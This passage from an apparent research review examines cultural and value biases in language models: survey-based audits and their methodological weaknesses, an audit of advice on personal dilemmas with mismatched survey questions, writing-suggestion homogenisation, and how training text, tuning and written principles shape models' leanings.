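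Averaging can't remove an error that every prompt shares, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English. They suggest that the survey may contribute as much to the lean as the models do. For instance, a model that tends to choose late options would look more permissive about abortion, because the permissive end of that scale comes last. But the model would also look unhappy, which counts towards survival values, so this tendency could not easily produce the whole pattern.

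Other tests support the same conclusion. Haslett and colleagues' results did not depend on asking in English or on a tendency to give high ratings, and Wightman and colleagues found a related pattern with a different survey. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Western-leaning default persisted under generic prompts, although how much country prompting helped depended heavily on the wording. The shared lean towards socially liberal answers is therefore probably real. Khan and colleagues themselves write that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid".

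The exact distances are unreliable. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, though it moved one Qwen model by only 0.11. GPT-4o was about twenty times as far from Jordan as from Finland, but this ratio is also fragile because the distance from Finland was only 0.20. Adding another 0.20 to that distance would halve the ratio, while the distance from Jordan would still be large.

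The choice of method can have an even larger effect. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with people in six countries, using the mean squared gap between answers. The gap was 0.009 between Americans and Britons, and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický took its most likely response, its gap from Americans was 0.188, larger than the gap between Germans and Iranians. When he sampled the responses at random instead, the gap was 0.022, which is about as close as one Western country is to another.

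Rankings of individual models are also unreliable. GPT-4o's noise-to-signal ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, so its position relative to Claude Sonnet 4.6 could change with the prompt. The extrapolation results also show that a model's views on professional matters can't be inferred from its answers about religion or family. Models may have a cultural bias on professional matters, but researchers have to measure it directly.

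### What a sound audit needs

Several checks follow from these studies:

- Settle the questions, prompts and scoring before seeing any results, and report at least one alternative prompt. Khan and colleagues also recommend having someone try to overturn the findings.
- Ask each question with the options in both orders. On a scale from 1 to 6, subtracting a reversed answer from 7 converts it back. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses the midpoint of the two results, without claiming that it is closer to the truth. *QSTN* (2025) presents software that automates the reversal, along with rewording and the removal of "don't know" options.
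- Keep the survey's original wording. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, to get round a refusal, and it became the least reliable of their ten questions.
- Report refusals separately. Filling the gaps with a midpoint makes a model that won't answer look moderate and stable.
- Sample dozens of answers to each question, as Libovický recommends, and report how much they vary.

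Good average agreement is also not enough to show that a model answers as people do, because people's answers to different questions are related. For example, those who want religion to have a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far such links in the models' answers differed from those in people's. The Mistral setup with the small gap of 0.022 scored 1.62 on this measure, while no two of the human populations differed by more than 0.95.

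An audit also needs something to compare its scores with. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees, and scored how well the answers reproduced the statistical patterns in the human data. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same employees scored 0.89.

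## Does the bias appear in everyday advice and writing?

Cultural bias in a model's survey answers matters more if it also affects the help people get when they ask about their marriage or let the model finish an email. Researchers have studied this less than survey answers, and the most informative study observed people writing with a model's help instead of testing models alone.

### Ten dilemmas

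In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In one, a woman who married six months ago writes that her husband and both families expect her to leave a career she spent years building. Others concern an arranged match, a degree course the student's parents chose, a family that thinks therapy is shameful, and a manager who has made a bad decision. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

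The imagined users lived in Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, Japan and the United States. Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, acted as judges. They scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, which means putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist, which means putting the person's own wishes first). A score of 3 meant balanced advice. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two judges' scores and compared the result with a figure from the World Values Survey, rescaled to run from 1 to 5:

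gap = advice score − survey score

A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than local opinion. The mean gap across all 840 answers was +0.76. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and Japan had the only negative one, at −0.43. The gaps for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) were similar, while Gemini's was smaller (+0.46).

The gap also varied by subject. It was +1.85 for the woman's career, about +1.8 for the arranged match and +1.44 for an unhappy marriage. The models were clearly more deferential than the survey figure on only one dilemma, whether to challenge the manager, where the gap was −0.26.

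### Separating language from country

A model can infer where a user lives from the language of the prompt, or the user can say where. To separate these cues, Jeripity Venkata wrote each dilemma in up to four versions, some with a sentence such as "I am from India".

| Version of the prompt | Average advice score |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 4.23 |
| Local language, no country | 3.94 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 |
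| English, country stated | 3.71 |

The English version that names no country is the same for every country, so each model answered it only once per dilemma, and those answers count as the American ones. The other nine countries each have the remaining three versions.

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of language when the model has already been told the country. On average, language had almost no effect, but the models differed. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. Both effects are small, and neither would clearly remain statistically significant after correcting for testing three models. Google Translate produced the local-language versions, so clumsy phrasing could account for some of the change.

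Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of stating the country when the language stays the same. The advice became 0.20 points more collectivist on average, with larger shifts for Mexico (0.53), China (0.45) and Nigeria (0.40). The advice for Brazil became 0.17 points less collectivist.

Nigeria also provides an accidental check on the scoring. The study used English as Nigeria's local language, so the Nigerian prompts that didn't name a country were word for word the same as the American ones. The answers scored 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States. The judges' instructions named the user's country, so the close scores suggest that they rated similar advice much the same way for a Nigerian as for an American. The identical prompts also mean that a Nigerian who writes in English and doesn't mention Nigeria gets the advice an American would get.

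### The survey questions behind the gaps

The comparison with local opinion has a serious fault. The audit identifies its survey questions by number, but most of those numbers belong to questions on other subjects in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Label in the audit | Question in the survey | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce | Would greater respect for authority be good or bad? | Arranged match, unhappy marriage |
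| Gender roles | How much confidence do you have in universities? | Woman's career |
| Authority | How much confidence do you have in the government? | Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor |
| Obedience | Do men make better business executives than women? | Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| Religion | How important is religion in your life? | Therapy, religious event |

Only the label for religion clearly fits. The mistake also seems to go beyond the labels. In the World Values Survey (2024) data for the United States, 1,438 people called greater respect for authority a good thing (coded 1), 828 did not mind (2) and 314 called it a bad thing (3). The average is 1.56, which the audit's formula converts as follows:

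1 + 4 × (1.56 − 1) / (3 − 1) ≈ 2.1

The audit gives 2.10 as the American figure for divorce. It therefore appears to have compared advice about marriage with opinions about authority.

The dilemma about the woman's career is the worst case. India gets the lowest possible score, 1.00, apparently because Indians have a lot of confidence in their universities. The same questionnaire had more suitable questions, including whether children suffer when their mother works for pay and whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. As a check, Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o match the dilemmas to the five survey measures. It largely agreed with the original choices, but the check only tested which label suited each dilemma, so it could not reveal that the label itself was wrong.

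The audit also gives Japan a score of exactly 5.00 on "divorce", which its formula would produce only if every Japanese respondent called greater respect for authority a bad thing. But the average in the World Values Survey (2021) record for Japan in 2010 is 2.73 out of 3, which converts to about 4.5. The audit may have stretched the scale to put the most extreme countries at its ends, which would exaggerate the differences between countries.

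The advice doesn't support Jeripity Venkata's conclusion, drawn from the negative gap, that models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society. Japanese users got answers averaging about 3.7, almost the same as Chinese and Mexican users. Stating the country made the advice to Japanese users 0.27 points more collectivist, a smaller shift than for Mexico, China or Nigeria. Japan stood out for its very high survey score.

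The headline gaps of +0.76, +1.85 and −0.43 therefore can't show how far the advice was from local opinion. They would be hard to interpret even with the right questions, because a 4 for advice is a rating of how strongly a reply favours the individual, while a 4 on a rescaled survey question is an average of many people's answers. The two scores aren't necessarily equivalent.

The advice scores can still be used on their own, and they averaged about 3.8, on the individualist side of balanced. Adding the survey figures back to the gaps gives average advice scores of about 4.3 for the woman's career and 4.2 for the arranged match, but only 3.1 for the manager. The dilemmas about the manager, the doctor and the parents' choice of degree share a survey question, so the lower result for the manager must come from the advice.

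### What the advice scores can show

The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Random disagreement mostly averages out over 840 answers, but a bias that both judges share would not. No people scored the answers, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may have the same individualist bias as the models they assessed.

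The wording of the dilemmas probably raised the scores too. The married woman writes, "I do not want to give up my career", and the person whose family opposes therapy writes, "I feel I genuinely need help". An adviser who takes these users at their word will look individualist. The wording of the dilemma about the manager encourages caution instead, because the user says that objecting openly could "seriously damage my career". Advice to be careful may simply protect the user's interests, so a score of 3.1 is weak evidence of deference to authority. With only ten dilemmas, details like these can determine which subjects appear most biased.

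It is also unclear whether a single scale from collectivist to individualist measures how societies differ. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Talhelm, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychologists have long misunderstood the two terms. *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026) describes some of the results. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 a statement that relationships matter more than one's own accomplishments, Americans averaged 4.6 and Chinese respondents 3.7. Chinese respondents agreed more that "winning is everything". Most cultural psychologists had expected the reverse in both cases. A judge that treats any advice to put relationships first as typically Chinese would make the same error.

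### Choosing between ten pieces of advice

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) avoided judges by having models choose between ready-made answers to 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education, science and other subjects. Each dilemma came with ten answers, one for each regional group in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. The answers did not name the regions, and the researchers rotated their order so that each region's answer appeared equally often in every position, which deals with the order effects that weaken many multiple-choice tests.

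A model with no preference would choose each region's answer 10 per cent of the time. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, at an average of 20.2 per cent, ranging from 16.1 per cent for a Cohere model to 30.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Germanic Europe followed at 12.4 per cent, then Sub-Saharan Africa at 11.5 and the English-speaking countries at 11.3. The Middle East and North Africa got 5.8 per cent and Eastern Europe 5.6. As with the questionnaires, "Western" is a poor name for this pattern, since the models chose Sub-Saharan African answers slightly more often than those from English-speaking countries.

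The Nordic answer had the largest share in every subject. Its share was highest for family (23.9 per cent) and nearly as high for science (21.9), education (21.2) and work (20.6). CCD-Bench suggests that the resemblance to northern Europeans may extend beyond sexuality, religion and authority to practical subjects closer to a profession. It also shows little sign of the difference between family and work that Didenko and colleagues found and that seems to appear in the dilemma about the manager.

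However, OpenAI's o3 model wrote all ten regional answers at once from descriptions of each region's values, so the "Nordic" answer is a model's idea of Nordic advice. Five reviewers and a lead reviewer checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region, but nobody asked people there to choose between the ten. If Jordanians and Bulgarians also preferred the Nordic answers, the models' choices would not show a bias against them. o3 may simply have written more attractive advice when the description emphasised equality and consensus.

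The models' explanations mentioned achievement in 37 per cent of cases and planning for the future in 35 per cent, but gender equality in fewer than 6 per cent. These explanations may not reflect what determined the choice. Rahman and Salam prefer to call the pattern a "trend", because favouring one reasonable answer over another doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

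Neither of these studies shows that a model's bias affects what people do. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o. Each suggestion was at most ten words long, and they could press a key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it.

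The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Few Indian participants chose these. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 participants without suggestions and 5 of the 36 with them, about the same proportion. Three participants with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none without. The share choosing an Indian public figure was 54 per cent without suggestions and 44 per cent with them, but the groups are too small for that difference to mean much.

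The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people wrote. One participant who wrote without them described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and setting off firecrackers at Diwali. An essay written with suggestions also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but called the festival a time for family gatherings "filled with happiness and warmth". With suggestions, essays about biryani lost details such as the Malabar style of cooking and the accompanying pickle, and gained phrases such as "rich flavors". These descriptions are accurate, but someone who had only read about the food could have written them.

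Agarwal and colleagues measured the change using software that turns each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 when both groups had them. Similarity also rose within each country, though by less.

The researchers then compared essays that one group wrote with suggestions to essays that the other wrote without them, to see which group was moving towards the other. Suggestions moved Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to those of unaided Americans, and Americans' essays 0.12 closer to those of unaided Indians. The shift towards American writing was larger, but both effects are small. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the same few dozen people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain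 than they are.

A separate program classified writers by country from their text alone. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9 per cent without suggestions to 60 per cent with them. Always answering "Indian" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time in the group with suggestions, so the program could barely tell the two countries' writers apart. The emails are the most relevant texts to work, and they contain few obvious clues such as the names of dishes. But the most common suggestions for them were stock phrases such as "finds you well", so Indians and Americans may both have moved towards a standard office style instead of one group adopting the other's.

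Models also make writing more alike for reasons unrelated to culture. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different chatbots gave very similar answers to creative tasks, as reported in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026). Agarwal and colleagues had no Indian-leaning version of the tool for comparison, so they can't say exactly how much of the convergence was cultural. They did rule out the possibility that the tool was just correcting Indians' grammar, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

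The Indian participants also relied on the tool more. Suggestions made up 53 per cent of their text, compared with 42 per cent for the Americans. This greater reliance could explain part of the difference in direction, but Agarwal and colleagues treat it as part of the effect, since a tool changes people's writing only as far as they use it. They also report that Americans benefited more from the tool, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. Total time saved was similar, at 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans.

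### Creative work with ChatGPT and ErnieBot

In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) first gave psychological questionnaires to versions 3.5 and 4 of both ChatGPT, an American model, and ErnieBot, Baidu's Chinese model. Each model's answers largely reflected the culture of its country of origin. Haslett and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model's origin made little difference. ChatGPT and ErnieBot may be unusual, or the language of the prompts may have contributed, since MIT Sloan describes research in which GPT and ERNIE both followed the cultural leanings of the language used.

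In an experiment, people then worked on creative tasks with a model from their own culture or the other one. When the cultures matched, people produced more useful ideas for local tasks, though not more novel ones. Matching did not have this effect on global tasks. Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to psychological flow, a state of absorption in a task. They found the same pattern in a field study that combined reports from employees and their supervisors.

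The restriction to local tasks makes sense if the matching model had more knowledge of local conditions, in which case facts could matter as much as values. Ratings of usefulness can also depend on who gives them. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, Chinese and Western assessors each rated stories from their own culture as more appropriate. If the people judging the ideas shared the users' culture, familiarity may explain some of the higher usefulness ratings. But in a campaign for local customers, being familiar to them is part of what makes an idea useful.

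### Should advice match local opinion?

The audit of dilemmas treats any difference between advice and local opinion as misalignment. This seems wrong for the woman whose husband wants her to stop working. Even if most people in the country disapproved of working wives, a friend in Lagos or Delhi would not tell her to give up her career for that reason. She has said what she wants, and a national average includes the views of people who would gain from her staying at home. The average is also a poor guide to her own values, since most of the variation in values lies within countries.

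A model that deferred to local opinion would also side with whoever already has more power in a family. In the essay *AI's Advice to Women?*, Jagielnicka (2026) argues that chatbots, which tailor advice to the person asking, can already harm women by making sexism "sound sensible". Aligning chatbots more closely with majority opinion could make this harm worse.

The main reply is that respecting someone's wishes still requires understanding where she lives. One woman who refuses her husband's demand might face an awkward month, while another might lose her home. Good advice depends on which of these is likely, whether an older relative could mediate and what she could legally keep. Advice that is based on an American setting may support her right to choose and still leave her unprepared for the consequences. A model can take her circumstances into account without agreeing with the husband.

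Advice that favours personal choice can still be biased. Some people want an arranged marriage, or would rather care for their parents than take a job abroad. A model that treats these wishes as problems to overcome is replacing the user's values with its own default. A better test than a survey average would be to reverse what the user wants. For example, the married woman could write that she wants to leave her job but her husband insists that she keep it. If a model supported her only when she chose the career, it would be promoting a particular view of how women should live rather than following her wishes. Jeripity Venkata did not include reversed versions, so the high individualism scores can't show whether the models were following users' wishes or promoting a particular way of living.

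Researchers disagree about what models should do instead. *Culturally-attuned AI* proposes that AI systems learn their values from the culture in which they operate, because conduct acceptable in one culture may be unacceptable in another. That is reasonable for matters like how formally to address a stranger, but it does not protect someone whose community is treating her badly. Rahman and Salam propose that models offer several options, name the values behind each and leave the decision to the user. This suits the married woman better, although a long list of options is little help to someone who needs to act quickly. A model could also still describe its preferred option most persuasively.

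The objection is much weaker for writing, because accepting a bland description of Diwali doesn't free an Indian user from an oppressive majority. Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking users for samples of their writing, so that a tool can follow each person's style instead of a national average or an American default.

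## Where does the bias come from?

The lean towards socially liberal answers could come from the text a model learns from, tuning on human feedback, the principles a developer writes down, or the language of the prompt. Any of these could produce the answers a finished model gives, so those answers can't show which is the cause. Kan and colleagues, for example, attribute the differences between Western and Chinese models to both stages of training, but they infer this from what the finished models wrote.

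Some developers also release the base model, which has been through the first stage of training but not the second, tuning. Researchers can ask both versions the same questions. If only the tuned version shows a bias, something in the tuning brought it out. This comparison gives stronger evidence than testing finished models alone, but such evidence exists mainly for the effects of training text and tuning.

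### Training text

English makes up 44.8 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Russian and German follow with about 6 per cent each. Hindi has 609 million speakers but a share of only 0.19 per cent, and Hausa has 94 million speakers and a share of 0.003 per cent. These figures come from Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*

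Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared a model's output with its training text in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model named more items it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the training text, and it named none for some rare cultures. It also mentioned extremely common items regardless of the culture in the prompt.

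More training text does not always reduce cultural bias. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) found that models working in Arabic had trouble with terms that had several meanings, even when those terms were frequent in the training text. The performance gap between Arab and Western terms was smaller in English. They trace the problem partly to tokenisation, the step that splits text into the chunks a model processes.

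Both studies are about knowledge, and a model can know little about Jordanian food without being biased about divorce. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) addresses values more directly by examining reward models, which score answers during tuning. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. The base models already differed in the same way, so at least some differences in values exist before tuning starts.

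*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment that swapped the tuning data between models. Models with the same base still had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. However, the experiment measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning, and cultural bias may have a different origin.

### Examples from Japan

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft 1,320 questions about culture that didn't name a place, such as what values shape family life. Translations brought the total to 31,680 questions in 24 languages. The researchers put these to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, and told each to be brief and choose the place itself. They used another model to identify the countries in each answer, and it was right for 98 per cent of the 264 answers they checked by hand.

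About two thirds of the answers were about a country where the question's language is official. Beyond those, Japan came up most often, with about 13,300 mentions compared with 9,500 for the United States. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times versus 2,028).

The amount of text in each language can't explain this. Japanese has a slightly smaller share of Common Crawl than German, yet the models mentioned Japan about six times as often as Germany. English-language websites may use Japan as a stock example of a distinctive culture. The study measures which country a model picks as an example, not whose values it expresses, so a model could describe Japanese family life and still answer a survey the way a typical Swede would.

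Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions, in English only, to find out when the preference arises. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343, but the base models left more questions without a usable answer (243, compared with 13 after tuning). As a share of the questions answered, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26 per cent, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26 per cent. The researchers conclude that tuning concentrates answers on both countries, but on average their figures support this only for Japan.

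After tuning, mentions of China rose in all three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, in one case from 32 to 310, and fell in the other five models. Tuning may therefore also bias a model towards its developer's country.

The open model family OLMo allows a finer comparison, because its developer releases versions from partway through tuning. Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference tuning, in which it learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. The table shows how many of the 1,320 questions led OLMo to mention each country before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and at the end of tuning.

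| Model | Japan | United States | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 64 → 130 → 163 | 97 → 520 → 566 | 109 → 252 → 53 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 61 → 361 → 221 | 216 → 390 → 368 | 155 → 33 → 44 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 35 → 395 → 478 | 186 → 212 → 171 | 608 → 85 → 41 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 35 → 453 → 386 | 186 → 213 → 289 | 608 → 88 → 200 |

In all four models, the largest change came from training on example answers, and later tuning left most of it in place. OLMo-2 7B moved mainly towards the United States, while the OLMo-3 models moved mainly towards Japan. Differences between the sets of example answers could explain this, but the researchers did not examine them.

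The comparison has a weakness, because the prompt used for the base models may have affected their answers. Base models only continue text, so the researchers gave them a prompt with sample answers that named two countries, and discarded any responses that repeated those countries. When they gave the same prompt to three tuned OLMo models, the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained, so the prompt alone can't account for the result.

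### Opinions before and after tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had already made this kind of comparison with opinions in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They tested two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chat models that developers had built from them. They used 245 questions that people in seven countries had been asked in international surveys.

Before tuning, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans on a 100-point similarity scale. After tuning, it was 3.5 points closer to Americans than to Nigerians. It was 0.3 points closer to Americans than to Jordanians before tuning and 4.5 points closer afterward. It was also closer to Americans than to Chinese people, and that gap grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The gaps between Americans and Germans or Australians did not change significantly. The other chat models showed similar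 trends.

They also had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models did about equally badly with all three. Supervised fine-tuning opened a gap, improving one Mistral version by 29 percentage points on American English, 20 on Nigerian and 15 on Indian. Tuning also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, so it did not narrow the models in every respect.

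GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers for three of the four chat models, so the backgrounds of human raters may not explain those models' bias. The reward model used to tune one of the three, Starling, ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the tuned chat model's ranking stayed close to that of its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that tuning leaves a model's preferences unchanged on subjects that the tuning data do not cover.

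Developers have since replaced these models, but later work also finds the shift towards the United States. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 44 factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as who the first president was. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer 50 per cent of the time, although it was correct in only 26 per cent of cases. This bias was stronger in tuned models than in their base versions. When several countries shared a language, though, the tuned models treated those countries more evenly.

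### Example answers and ratings

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about which part of tuning matters, because the researchers trained the models themselves and could change one part at a time. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca, two public sets of example answers. During training, they repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

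Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability that it would give a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca made it more supportive of immigration instead. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets' examples about immigration, of which 72 per cent were neutral in WildChat and 67 per cent were supportive in Alpaca. The creators of both datasets meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions about immigration.

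Preference tuning with two widely used datasets then changed the models' positions very little. These datasets pair a better answer with a worse one, but the two usually took the same position and differed in style, so the preferences taught the models little about values. When the researchers made pairs that took opposite positions, some tuning methods did shift the models considerably. Raters can therefore change a model's values, but only if the answers they compare express different values.

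WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which may be why the answers in it are so often neutral. If developers in several countries fine-tune on answers from the same few models, their models could end up with similar values. That might help explain why Chinese models' values are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people, but Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation or compare the models with national populations.

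Tuning can also make models differ. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven base models and their tuned versions short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the tuned version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction Bladon and Bent expected from the developer's location, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

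The study's title overstates its findings. Tuning also uses data, and the comparison can't separate the influence of raters from that of example answers. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. A base model imitates many kinds of writers and may look neutral because opposing views in its training text balance out. Tuning then makes one kind of answer much more likely. If so, the views come from the training text, and tuning largely determines which ones users see.

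### Written principles

Developers can also have a model judge answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic's 2023 "constitution" for Claude drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). The current version has fewer rigid rules and relies more on broad values such as wisdom.

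*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises this approach for involving too few people. The 2023 principles dealt with other cultures through instructions such as choosing the answer least likely to offend "a non-western audience". The paper identifies only one version that involved more people, and it consulted only US citizens.

A commitment to equal rights would probably move a model towards the liberal end of survey questions on homosexuality or women's work. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* points out that the values of WEIRD societies overlap with human-rights principles, and concludes that a lean towards those values is not always harmful. Written principles are therefore a plausible cause of the bias, but this is inferred from their content. To measure their effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without them. Anthropic's list also can't directly explain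 why other developers' models lean the same way.

### The language of the prompt

Someone who writes in Danish probably lives in Denmark, so a model could answer as Danes would without being told the country. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this on three OpenAI models and three sizes of Google's Gemma. They asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on a subject and report the replies. They then compared the share of imagined people in favour with the real share in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They scored the models by rank correlation across subjects, which measures how closely a model's ordering of positions by popularity matches the real ordering in a country.

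The languages were chosen to distinguish two possible causes. If training text determines a model's values, Danish prompts should bring out Danish values, because most Danish text comes from Denmark. If tuning that is mostly in English determines them, the answers should resemble American opinion whatever the language of the prompt.

The results do not clearly support either explanation. In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched people in the Netherlands. In Danish, three of the six matched Americans better than they matched Danes, and in Portuguese, none matched Americans better than they matched local people. The best scores were only around 0.4.

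Rystrøm and colleagues also found that models that performed better in a language didn't reliably come closer to its speakers' values. For Gemma they did, in all four languages. For the OpenAI models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local values less well. How consistently a model answered predicted its score better than its language skills did. The models were less consistent than repeated samples of real survey respondents, so some of the differences between languages may be noise.

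Language has a much clearer effect on the examples a model chooses. In the study of Japanese culture, 31 per cent of answers in English were about an English-speaking country, while 83 per cent of answers in Assamese were about India, where Assamese is an official language. Language seems to affect advice less, since it had almost no average effect in the audit of personal dilemmas once the prompt stated the country.

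Bladon and Bent found that the French model Mistral disfavoured France when asked in English but favoured it when asked in French. In English, however, it put only 9 per cent of its probability on the two permitted answers, so the size of the change is uncertain. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven tuned models towards China. On average, the tuned models moved slightly further in that direction than their base versions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The language of the prompt can strengthen or weaken a lean, but it can't be the main source, because models also lean towards liberal or American answers in other languages.

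### Are professionals' views scarce in the training text?

None of these studies tested opinions specific to a profession. Tao and colleagues, who compared models with teachers, suggest that models reflect public debate about AI and feedback from people who mostly aren't teachers, rather than classroom experience. This is a hypothesis, because they did not examine any training data.

Ordinary teachers' views on AI in schools are plausibly scarce in the text that models learn from. Journalists, politicians and companies that sell classroom software publish a great deal on the subject, while teachers discuss it in staff rooms, closed online groups and meetings that leave no public record. A teacher who finds a chatbot slightly useful for worksheets has little reason to write an article about it, so published views may be stronger than typical ones. Teachers' views would be even scarcer in languages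 with little text online. Surveys such as TALIS record what ordinary teachers think, but only as a few tables of percentages among an enormous number of opinion pieces.

The hypothesis would explain why most of the models Tao and colleagues tested overstated both the benefits and the risks that teachers see in AI, since public debate includes a lot of both enthusiasm and alarm. But a general tendency to agree would have the same effect, because the survey measures how far teachers agree with five statements about benefits and five about risks. Bhatia and colleagues' results with Alpaca show that example answers can make a model more supportive in general.

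Researchers could test the two explanations separately. They could search OLMo's public training text for writing by teachers from each country and check whether the model's answers are more accurate for countries with more of it. They could also ask base and tuned models the same teacher questions, with half the statements reversed. If the high scores appeared only after tuning and the models agreed with the reversed statements too, a tendency to agree would be the better explanation.

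## Do models know what teachers in different countries think of AI?

Teachers' opinions of AI are a good test of whether models can report a profession's views, because a large international survey has recorded those opinions. In 2026, Tao and colleagues compared the survey with answers from four companies' models. Most of the models overstated the benefits that teachers see in AI, usually overstated the risks as well, and gave much the same answers for France as for Viet Nam.

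### The survey of teachers

The human answers come from the 2024 round of the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the survey, but many non-members take part. Researchers sample schools in each country and then teachers within those schools. They aim for about 4,000 teachers from 200 schools at each level of education, according to the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025). Most respondents teach in lower secondary schools, roughly grades 6 to 9, although some countries also surveyed primary or upper secondary teachers. The audit used answers from 278,383 teachers in 55 countries and territories.

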